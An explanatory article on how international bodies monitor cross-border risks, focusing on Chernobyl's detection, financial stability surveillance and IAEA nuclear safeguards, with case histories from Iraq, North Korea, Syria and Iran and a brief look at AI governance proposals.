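# International monitoring of global risks: nuclear material, disease, finance and advanced AI

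## What does it mean to monitor a global risk?

Monitoring a global risk means continually collecting and assessing information about a danger that crosses borders. States have jointly set up international bodies to do this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in weapons. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for weaknesses in the global financial system, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does related work on national economies. The World Health Organization (WHO) watches for disease outbreaks, and a test-ban organisation in Vienna monitors for nuclear explosions.

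On the morning of 28 April 1986, two days after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, radiation alarms sounded at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear power plant on Sweden's east coast. The workers passing through had just crossed open ground, and checks inside the reactor buildings found nothing wrong. By about one o'clock, Swedish defence researchers had worked out that there had been a reactor accident, probably in the western Soviet Union, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The Soviet news agency Tass admitted to an accident only that evening, after the Swedish reports had reached Moscow, as a former Reuters correspondent recalls in The Baron's *Memories of Chernobyl 40 years on* (2026).

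### Safety, security and stability

The IAEA's glossary of nuclear terms defines safety as proper operation, the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their consequences. Chernobyl was a failure of safety. Security concerns people who mean harm, such as someone who steals plutonium from a store. The IAEA acknowledges that there is no exact line between the two. Controlling who enters a plant serves both, and sabotage can release radiation just as a broken valve can. For a monitor, the difference is mostly that thieves and saboteurs try to avoid detection. Safeguards are the IAEA's measures for verifying that no state turns its nuclear material to weapons. They differ from both safety and security because the party under suspicion may be the government that runs the plant.

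Stability is a property of a whole connected system rather than of any single plant or vault. *Main concepts*, from Luxembourg's central bank (BCL), quotes the European Central Bank's definition of a stable financial system as one "capable of withstanding shocks and the unravelling of financial imbalances". The financial system failed to withstand the 2007 slump in American housing. An IMF article republished by the chamber of commerce EACCNY describes how contagion from that slump shook markets and economies around the world. Losses spread through the ties between lenders, borrowers and markets.

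Finance also supplies two terms that are useful for monitoring other risks. A shock is the event that sets off a crisis, and a vulnerability is a weakness that has already built up in the system and makes the shock worse. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Conceptual Framework for Assessing Financial Stability* (2025) defines vulnerabilities as "characteristics of the financial system that amplify shocks", and resilience as whatever dampens shocks.

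Suppose a bank holds bonds worth 100, which it bought with 97 of borrowed money and 3 of its own. If the bonds lose 4 per cent of their value, the bank has assets of 96 and debts of 97, so it is insolvent. If it had put in 10 of its own money, it would have lost less than half of that and stayed solvent. The fall in price is the shock, and the bank's small share of its own money is the vulnerability. That vulnerability also endangers others, because a bank in trouble sells its bonds quickly, which pushes the price down further for everyone who holds them. *A Monitoring Framework for Global Financial Stability*, by the IMF economists Adrian, He and colleagues (2019), puts this loop of falling prices and forced selling at the centre of its account of crises.

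Financial monitors spend most of their effort on vulnerabilities because shocks come from outside and are hard to predict, whereas imbalances grow inside the system, where they can be measured. The RBA makes the same point about Australia, a small open economy that cannot prevent a shock that starts overseas but can find out how well its own system would withstand one. The FSB (2021) also built its framework for surveillance (in finance, the routine watching of a whole system for signs of trouble) around vulnerabilities, with a common vocabulary for its members. However, vulnerabilities build up while the price of risk looks low, which is when a warning sounds least plausible. A radiation gauge, by contrast, detects a release very well but would have shown nothing about the state of the Chernobyl reactor a week before the accident.

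### The chain from signal to action

Monitoring any global risk requires five steps: signal, check, assessment, warning and action. The Swedish record is detailed enough to trace all five.

A signal is an unusual reading, and Sweden had one before the gate alarm. The radiation institute had 25 permanent stations that recorded gamma radiation around the clock, and the level began to rise at some of them on 27 April. The institute started its emergency work only the next day, after news from Forsmark reached it at around ten in the morning.

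The check establishes whether the signal is real and means what it appears to mean. Forsmark's staff looked for a leak in their buildings and chimneys and found none. A research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast then also reported abnormal radiation levels, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had them too. That afternoon, air force jets collected samples at altitudes of up to 12 kilometres, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a reactor-powered satellite had fallen to earth.

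Assessment means finding out what has happened, where, and how bad it is. The Swedish defence researchers heard of the problem at 12.15 and took the latest filter from their air sampler in Stockholm. The proportions of different radioactive substances on it pointed to a reactor accident. Wind calculations, which their computers received automatically each morning, showed that the air had passed over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

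A warning gives the assessment to someone who can act on it, and action is what that person then does. In Sweden the main action was to keep dairy cows indoors wherever the grass was too contaminated. This kept radioactive iodine in dairy milk well below the limit of 2,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per litre, with high readings at about a tenth of that. The warnings had a more mixed reception, and pharmacies reported that sales of iodine pills rose even though the authorities said repeatedly that nobody needed them.

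A hypothetical case shows how much the steps depend on one another. At midnight, a chemical works leaks solvent into a river that supplies a city thirty hours downstream, in the next country. At six in the morning, a sensor at the border gives a high reading. A laboratory confirms it by noon, and by three in the afternoon a toxicologist has worked out that the water will be harmful when it reaches the city at six the next morning. An official telephones the water company, which closes its intake and draws on a reservoir.

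A failure at any step can undermine the whole system. If the sensor's battery is flat, the laboratory has nothing to test. Without a second sample, the city may cut off its water because of a faulty sensor, and will trust the next warning less. If the toxicologist underestimates the river's speed, the intake may close after the solvent is in the pipes. If an official needs a minister's signature to call a city in another country, the warning may come too late. And if the water company gets the warning but has no reservoir, the earlier work is wasted.

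If each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works 59 per cent of the time. A perfect sensor would raise that to 66 per cent, while a warning step that works half the time would lower it to 33 per cent. Spending on better detection therefore achieves little where the weakness is in warning people or in how they respond, and those later steps are often outside the monitor's control. For instance, the FSB committee that assesses weaknesses, which cannot order banks to act, alerts other committees and standard-setting bodies to whatever needs a change of policy, as the FSB's *Vulnerabilities Assessment* sets out.

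### Five sources of information

Most monitoring starts from self-reports, which are what a government, a bank or a plant operator discloses about itself. Reporters know their own operations better than any outsider does, and reports can cover every site at once for little money. But they contain only what the reporter knows and is willing to tell. Moscow announced nothing for two days after the Chernobyl accident, and treaties concluded afterwards oblige their members to report such accidents. Honest reports can also be mistaken. Sweden's defence researchers were first told of a presumed release at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, when the radiation had come from Chernobyl.

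Inspectors check whether a report matches what it describes. In 2024 IAEA staff visited over 1,300 facilities and made more than 3,000 inspections, or a little over two per facility on average. Inspectors can count, weigh and sample material, and they plan their work around the amount that might yield a bomb. They can establish only the state of the places they are allowed to enter, on the day they visit. A visit to a declared building may reveal nothing about an undeclared one next door.

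Remote sensors can detect an accident in another country without that country's permission. Sweden had designed its air samplers to verify bans on nuclear tests, and they worked just as well for the Chernobyl accident in 1986. But a sensor registers only what reaches it. The largest increase at the fixed gamma stations was tenfold, and some stations showed none, while the level around the town of Gävle, where it had rained, rose about a hundredfold. Only surveys from the air and on the ground gave the full map. The source of the fallout was also uncertain at first. Jensen and Lindhe recorded that autumn, in *Monitoring the fallout*, that suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is.

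Open sources are materials anyone can read or buy, such as news, company accounts, scientific papers and commercial satellite pictures. They are quick, and no government controls all of them. Reuters' Moscow office, for example, learned of the Chernobyl accident from reports of Swedish measurements. They also contain mistakes. The correspondent's recollection in The Baron dates this to 26 April, the day of the explosion, but the Swedish alarm came two days later. Open sources are most useful for suggesting where to look, and a monitor has to confirm what they suggest by other means.

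In peer review, specialists from one country examine another country's arrangements. This can show whether rules, staff and plans are adequate before anything goes wrong. In October 2026, for example, the FSB reported that fewer than half of the jurisdictions it had reviewed had plans to provide enough emergency funding when banks fail. But reviewers depend on what their hosts show them and are there to judge competence, so they are unlikely to expose a government that is hiding something.

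### The main bodies compared

| Body | Founding date | Legal basis | Membership | May it enter a site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | July 1957 | Its own treaty, the IAEA Statute | 181 states | Yes, under safeguards agreements with states |
| FSB | April 2009 | Association under Swiss law, without a treaty | 71 institutions, including authorities from 25 jurisdictions | No |
| IMF | December 1945 | Its own treaty, the Articles of Agreement | About 190 states | No right of inspection; staff visit by agreement |
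| WHO | 1948 | Its own treaty, the WHO constitution | 193 states | Only with the state's consent |
| Test-ban organisation | November 1996 | Resolution of the states that signed the test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force | More than 180 signatory states | Not until the treaty is in force |

The IAEA figure is the December 2025 count in Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The WHO figure is less settled. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* gives 193, excluding the United States, which has withdrawn. Argentina has also given notice that it is leaving, but in May 2026 the WHO's assembly only "noted" the letter, according to BSS's *WHO members note Argentina's withdrawal letter* (2026). Health Policy Watch's *WHO Assembly Declines Argentina's Withdrawal* explains that the WHO treats states that leave as inactive members who may return.

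Of the five bodies in the table, only the IAEA routinely sends inspectors into sites. States gave it that access in separate agreements, for one narrow purpose. A treaty alone does not explain the access, since the IMF and the WHO have treaties too.

### Enforcing rules and keeping a system steady

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recounts that people working on AI policy began to cite the IAEA, the FSB and similar bodies as examples to follow in 2023, because someone abroad can misuse an AI system from one country to do harm in another. The United Nations (2024) also looks to nuclear energy and aviation for lessons in monitoring, but cautions that AI is decentralised in a way those fields are not.

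Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023) sorts the proposals into seven models by an institution's purpose. Five deal with scientific consensus, political norms, the coordination of regulation, joint research and the sharing of benefits. The other two matter most for monitoring. In the first, institutions enforce standards or restrictions to prevent the making, spread or irresponsible use of something dangerous. Their tools include bans, licences, export controls, registers of key materials and verification, which means checking whether a declaration is true and complete. The usual example is the IAEA's safeguards department. The second model is stabilisation and emergency response. These institutions look for weaknesses across a system, give warning while there is still time to act, and help states coordinate when something has gone wrong. The usual example is the FSB.

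Enforcement and stabilisation need different evidence. An enforcer needs a rule that can be broken and enough proof to accuse a government of breaking it. A stabiliser accuses no one, so it can warn its members when harm is only likely, but they can more easily ignore it. The models describe functions, and one organisation can perform both. Maas and Villalobos place the IAEA's safeguards under enforcement and its 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents under emergency response.

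Both models have drawn objections as patterns for AI. Critics of the first point out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, took forty years to strengthen its verification powers through the Additional Protocol of 1997, and that there is unlikely to be that much time with AI. Stewart, one of the critics whom Maas and Villalobos cite, argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do uranium, and would rather copy the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. Maas and Villalobos themselves question the second model because an international response may be too slow to counter a dangerous system that is already in use.

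## How does the IAEA check that nuclear material has not been diverted?

IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. Plant operators keep records of their nuclear material, their government reports the figures to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site. They are looking for diversion, which the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines as taking nuclear material out of peaceful activities to make weapons or "for purposes unknown". Plutonium removed from a civilian plant therefore counts as diverted if the government will not explain where it went, and inspectors do not have to find a bomb or prove intent.

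A government could cheat by removing declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. It could misuse a reactor, for instance, by secretly adding extra uranium and taking out the plutonium that forms. Bookkeeping works well against removal, less well against misuse and not at all against a secret plant, so the IAEA has had to add other methods.

### What states agree to

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise to accept safeguards and not to acquire nuclear weapons. The template for their safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. These agreements are called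 comprehensive because they cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including any the government has failed to declare.

The IAEA's normal procedures do not cover all nuclear material. They start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they exclude uranium in mines and ore-processing plants. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as powering submarines. It must first make an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to put the material in a weapon, but the usual checks do not apply while the material is in that use.

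The state also has to describe each nuclear plant's layout, what material it will hold and how that material will flow through it. Inspectors use this description to decide where to measure and where to put cameras. The original deadline for providing it was 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, by which time the plant was largely finished. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, approved a stricter rule under which a state reports a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

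Eight countries have narrower arrangements. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states each offer a list of civilian plants, and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect. In these countries, inspectors can vouch only for the plants and materials these arrangements cover.

### How much material, and how soon

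The IAEA measures a possible diversion in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA also uses conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The quantities and conversion times below come from the glossary, and the last column gives the traditional goals for detecting a sudden diversion.

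| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
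| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The quantities allow for losses in chemical processing and machining, so they exceed what ends up in a weapon. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and at least 20 per cent of highly enriched uranium. Measured in uranium-235, the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is three times that for highly enriched uranium, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further, and enrichment leaves some of the uranium-235 in the waste. The significant quantity for natural uranium is ten tonnes, which contains about 70 kg of uranium-235.

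The IAEA's timeliness goals follow from its rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, that detection time should correspond roughly to conversion time. The goal for used fuel is three months because the fuel is intensely radioactive, so separating its plutonium requires remote-controlled chemistry. The conversion time estimates assume that the cheat has already built secret workshops and rehearsed every process on substitute metals. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

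The time between inspections is least well matched to the time needed to make bomb parts when the material is most dangerous. A government that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could, by the IAEA's estimate, have bomb parts ready about three weeks before the next one. Cameras and seals partly cover the time between inspections. However, the IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activities, because such a state probably lacks the secret workshops that the estimates assume.

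### The material balance

For accounting purposes, the IAEA divides plants into material balance areas. The operator measures whatever enters or leaves an area and periodically takes stock of what is inside. Inspectors attend the stocktaking or come soon after it, and then work out the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. According to its records, 600 kg should remain. If the operator finds 560 kg, then 40 kg is unaccounted for.

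In an ordinary power reactor, the amount of nuclear material should match the records exactly. The fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count and identify individually, so any discrepancy points to a mistake or possible diversion. In a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, the material is a liquid or a powder. Every weighing and laboratory analysis has a small error, and some plutonium clings to pipes, filters and the insides of tanks, where the operator can only estimate the amount from a model. Even if no plutonium has been diverted, the measured total will almost never match the records exactly, and about half the time it will be higher.

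The size of a normal error depends on the type of plant. In the 1970s the IAEA drew up standards from operating experience, and its glossary still lists them. The expected uncertainty in a balance is 0.2 per cent at an enrichment plant, 0.3 per cent at a plant that makes uranium fuel, 1 per cent at one that reprocesses plutonium and 25 per cent at a separate waste store.

These percentages are standard deviations. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kg. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest operator's figure will fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three. The missing 40 kg in the example is therefore unremarkable, although it equals five significant quantities.

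The IAEA has to decide how big a discrepancy should trigger an alarm. If it sets the threshold at 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg, a plant with no missing material will trigger a false alarm about one year in twenty. A real loss of 132 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to be twice the threshold, or 3.3 standard deviations. That is roughly 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

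Critics of safeguards have long pointed out that a system meant to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium cannot reliably detect the loss of thirty times as much by annual accounting alone. The problem is much less severe for ordinary reactor fuel. A factory that handles 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4 per cent, processes 40,000 kg of uranium-235. With a measurement uncertainty of 0.3 per cent, the same calculation gives a reliably detectable loss of just under 400 kg, or about five significant quantities. Whoever took it would still need an enrichment plant to make it usable in a weapon.

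The usual response starts with balancing the books more often. If the plutonium plant does this every month, it handles about 667 kg per balance and the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg. Inspectors would then have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss of 22 kg, or under three significant quantities, in a single month. Some large plants go further with near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator records each movement of material and shares the data with the IAEA almost at once.

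Monthly testing helps a good deal against a sudden theft, but less than the calculation suggests. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, give an honest plant a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. To bring that back to 5 per cent, the IAEA would have to raise the monthly threshold, which would increase the detectable loss to about 28 kg. Nobody can directly measure the plutonium in the pipes and tanks of a running plant, which adds to the error.

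Frequent balances are less effective against slow theft. Someone who took 5 kg a month would have 60 kg after a year, and no single month would look odd. The IAEA can add up the monthly figures to look for a drift. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the whole year is about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated scale produces the same error every month, and if most of the error is like this, the standard deviation rises back towards 80 kg. The criticism is therefore right about bookkeeping, and inspectors have to rely mainly on physical barriers and on watching what the plant does to catch a slow theft from a large plutonium plant.

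### Measuring, sealing and watching

Unlike bank auditors, who can usually assume that the bank does not want its money stolen, safeguards inspectors cannot assume that a plant's operator wants to prevent diversion, because the government may control the operator. An operator can make the books balance by inventing shipments or overstating waste. It can also replace real fuel elements with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the visit. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements and compare them with the declared figures, item by item.

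Inspectors seldom measure everything. Suppose a store has 200 drums, each meant to hold 2 kg of plutonium. If four were empty, one significant quantity would be missing. An inspector who checks 32 drums at random has an even chance of finding at least one of the four. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector has to check 105, more than half the store. Because a high detection probability takes so much inspection work, the IAEA sets different targets for different materials and states.

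Inspectors can detect an empty or dummy drum fairly easily, because nuclear material gives off radiation that a portable detector can register through the container, and plutonium also produces heat. The removal of only part of the contents is harder to detect, and a loss of half a per cent from every drum is the hardest. To find such a small loss, inspectors weigh the drums and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratories, where chemists dissolve them and measure the uranium or plutonium precisely.

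Once inspectors have measured a container, they can seal it. The seal shows whether someone has opened the container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. If it is intact at the next visit, the inspectors can usually accept the earlier measurement. The fuel in a closed reactor core also stays under seal until the operator next opens the core, which may be 18 months later. Cameras cover places where workers must move material, such as the pond where used fuel cools. An IAEA paper from 1989 also lists detectors for movement, radiation and reactor power as surveillance devices. Inspectors can use a record of reactor power to detect misuse, since making extra plutonium takes extra hours of operation.

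Process monitoring applies the same idea inside a reprocessing plant. Instruments measure the level and density of the liquid in each tank, which can reveal an unexplained transfer even when it is too small to stand out in the annual balance. A thief then has to take the plutonium, falsify both the accounts and the instrument readings, and get the material past the cameras and radiation detectors at the exits. Each of these obstacles makes a slow theft riskier, though nobody can combine them into a single detection probability as neatly as they can combine the accounting errors.

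Seals and cameras preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material has been. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). When the record is broken, inspectors must measure everything again, which requires access. In Iran, for example, a year after the June 2025 war, inspectors had still not been able to inspect the plants that were hit, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

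In *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, Madden (2026) urges designers of new reactors to plan for this equipment before construction, because adding it later can require an expensive rebuild. Madden is an evaluator in the safeguards department, which has a direct interest in easier inspections, but operators also benefit if inspectors interrupt their work less.

### Looking beyond the declaration

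For the first two decades of comprehensive agreements, inspectors concentrated on the plants that states had declared. The agreements also covered undeclared material, but gave the IAEA few practical means of looking for it. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 exposed this weakness. In 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, a separate agreement that a state may add to its existing one. The IAEA told its General Conference that 144 states had a protocol in force as of 30 June 2025.

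A state with an additional protocol has to tell the IAEA much more about its nuclear industry. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains what to report and when. The state must declare its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines, every building on a nuclear site, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also report exports of certain non-nuclear goods that have nuclear uses, such as the very pure graphite that some reactors need to make plutonium from natural uranium. A single declaration may reveal little, so inspectors look for inconsistencies, such as a country that makes enrichment parts but has declared no enrichment plant.

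The protocol also gives inspectors complementary access, which lets them visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. The state may cover sensitive equipment or restrict the route, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Inspectors may not use this access to visit every declared location routinely. They may use it only to check for undeclared material at a nuclear site, to resolve a doubt or inconsistency, or to confirm that an old plant is out of use.

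Much of the value of an inspection comes from swabbing a plant for dust. Enrichment and reprocessing release microscopic particles that settle on surfaces and are very hard to clean away completely. Inspectors rub cotton cloths over benches, ducts and floors, and laboratories measure the proportions of uranium isotopes in single particles. If a plant has declared enrichment to 4 per cent and a particle turns out to be 60 per cent uranium-235, the operator has to explain the difference. Such a particle does not always prove cheating, because second-hand equipment can carry particles from another country. It also does not show how much material there once was.

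The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua. Such samples have led the agency to ask some of its most serious questions, including those about uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran (Grossi, *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, June 2025).

Satellite images help inspectors decide where to go. The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial images in 2025. Analysts compare them with the declared site plans and look for new buildings, unusual security or changes in the flow of cooling water. But an image shows only the outside of a building, and an enrichment plant can look like an ordinary warehouse. Inspectors still need access to find out what is inside, and they have far less access in states without an additional protocol.

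### Judging a state as a whole

Inspectors used to follow the Safeguards Criteria, a set of rules that the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995. The criteria set how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant, whatever country it was in. This was even-handed, but it meant that most of the effort went to the countries with the most declared plants, including some that gave little cause for concern.

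The IAEA now draws up a plan for each state. Its analysts first identify the routes by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. In one route described in the IAEA's glossary, the state takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the product into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors can target any step of this route, for example by counting the fuel more often, watching the reprocessing plant more closely, or searching for purchases that a metal workshop would need. The analysis considers what the state could technically do, not what it intends.

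Six factors then shape the plan, including the state's technical abilities, the quality of its own accounting, how well it cooperates and whether inspectors can arrive at short notice. Some governments, including Russia's, worried that the IAEA would use such judgements to treat countries differently for political reasons. In 2014 the IAEA's staff assured the Board that the factors were objective and that the approach created no new rights or obligations. The worry is reasonable, since cooperation is harder to measure than an amount of nuclear material. But identical inspections everywhere would waste effort, because a state with no way of separating plutonium from used fuel needs less scrutiny than one that can do it within months.

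### The yearly conclusions

Each year the IAEA evaluates what it knows about each state and publishes its conclusions in the Safeguards Statement. The conclusions for 2024 cover 190 states and appear in full in a table from Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA.

| Agreements in force | States | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
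| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; assessment of undeclared material continues |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | No conclusion |
| Agreement on particular items | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
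| Voluntary offer by a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected plants remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

The IAEA may conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, or only that its declared material did. Inspectors can check declared material against a list and measure how thoroughly they have checked it. The IAEA calls the statement about all material the broader conclusion, and draws it only for states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force. Its staff must have found no sign of diversion, of misuse at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion in 1999, and for 2024 it did so for 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, about 41 per cent.

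Even the broader conclusion means only that the IAEA has looked widely and found nothing suspicious. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible and promises "credible assurances" instead. Lacking the broader conclusion does not mean that a country is under suspicion. The assessment can take years in a country with a large nuclear industry, and a country without a protocol cannot get the broader conclusion however honest it is.

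States that obtain the broader conclusion usually get lighter inspections. Of the 75, 71 were under what the IAEA calls integrated safeguards, with fewer routine checks at some plants. The reasoning is that spent fuel is of little use to a government that has no secret plant to process it. Lighter inspections free inspectors for other work and give governments a practical reason to accept the protocol. But if the IAEA drew the broader conclusion by mistake, it would miss the secret plant and also relax its checks on the material that could supply it.

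The 15 states without a conclusion have little or no nuclear material. They signed small quantities protocols, which suspend most safeguards procedures. The Board tightened the standard text in 2005, but these states still have the old version, which limits what inspectors can do there. The IAEA still drew conclusions for states in this position for 2023. It then decided that too much time had passed since 2005, so the 15 states have no conclusion for 2024 because of a stricter policy, not because of new evidence against them.

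By July 2026 safeguards applied in 192 states, according to Madden. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before. In 2023, inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That is equivalent to only about 38 people in the field worldwide on any given day. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, described its work in 2026 as under more financial strain than ever, just as more countries plan to build reactors.

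## What have nuclear inspections caught and what have they missed?

Most inspections find nothing wrong, so safeguards are judged mainly by their results in a few countries. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, but within months of their first visit to North Korea they found that its declaration was false. In 2003 they correctly reported finding no sign of a revived programme in Iraq. In Iran they found traces of undeclared uranium, but since June 2025 they have lost track of a declared uranium stock large enough for about ten bombs.

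### Iraq's hidden programme

During the 1980s, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check its highly enriched reactor fuel, and the fuel was always there. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on several ways of enriching uranium in other buildings on the same site and at places the inspectors never visited. The most advanced method used huge electromagnets, and the United States had largely abandoned it after the Second World War because it was so expensive. The inspectors found no fuel missing because the secret programme did not use it. Iraq did not plan to seize the fuel and rush to build one bomb until after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Gulf War began before it had extracted any uranium.

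The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and the first team arrived in May. The decisive information came from an Iraqi defector, who told American officials about the magnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium. On 28 June, inspectors following American intelligence photographed lorries carrying the magnets away from a military base while guards fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to its enrichment work on 7 July, less than two months after the first inspection.

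The discovery prompted earlier reporting of new plants and the Additional Protocol, and it also led the IAEA to accept information from governments' intelligence services. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency could demand a special inspection, which is a visit to a place the state has not declared.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing laboratory in Yongbyon, and chemists worked out when the plutonium had been separated. One form of plutonium decays into americium, and half of it is gone after about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the plutonium's age. The samples had several ages, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times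 and might have had kilograms of it instead of grams.

American satellite pictures showed two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding waste that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993, about nine months after the first inspection, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal that June, but in 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made.

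Later that year, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and new reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enrichment. Inspectors were confined to Yongbyon and had little chance of detecting it. North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors that December and left the NPT in January 2003. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

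Apart from a return between 2007 and 2009, the IAEA has since monitored North Korea from a distance. In 2024 it inferred from occasional discharges of cooling water that a reactor was running (UN News, *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access*, 2024). A year later it judged that reprocessing had "likely" resumed (UN News, 2025). Satellite images can support such a judgement, but they cannot show how much plutonium was separated.

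### Iraq again, and Syria

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, under a Security Council resolution and the threat of an American invasion. The United States said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Its evidence included aluminium tubes that could have been used in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors traced the tubes to a rocket programme. They also received documents about a supposed purchase of uranium from Niger, which they soon recognised as forgeries, partly because names and titles were wrong.

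On 7 March 2003, after about three months of inspections, Blix's successor Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He asked for more time, but the invasion began within two weeks. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which had searched the occupied country with far more people, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

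In Syria, the IAEA learned of a suspected reactor only after Israel had bombed it in September 2007. The United States shared its intelligence the following April. Inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria had already cleared the rubble and put up a new building, and it refused further visits. The IAEA did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

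### Iran's undeclared sites

An exiled opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors first saw it in February 2003, and by November they had established that Iran had been hiding nuclear work for 18 years. Under diplomatic pressure, Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006 but did not ratify it.

A second investigation began with documents that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse and that Israel made public in 2018. The documents pointed to places Iran had never declared. Inspectors swabbed one of these in early 2019 and found uranium particles. Iran kept inspectors out of two others for months in 2020, and they found particles there too once they got in. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog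 board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran maintains that its programme has always been peaceful.

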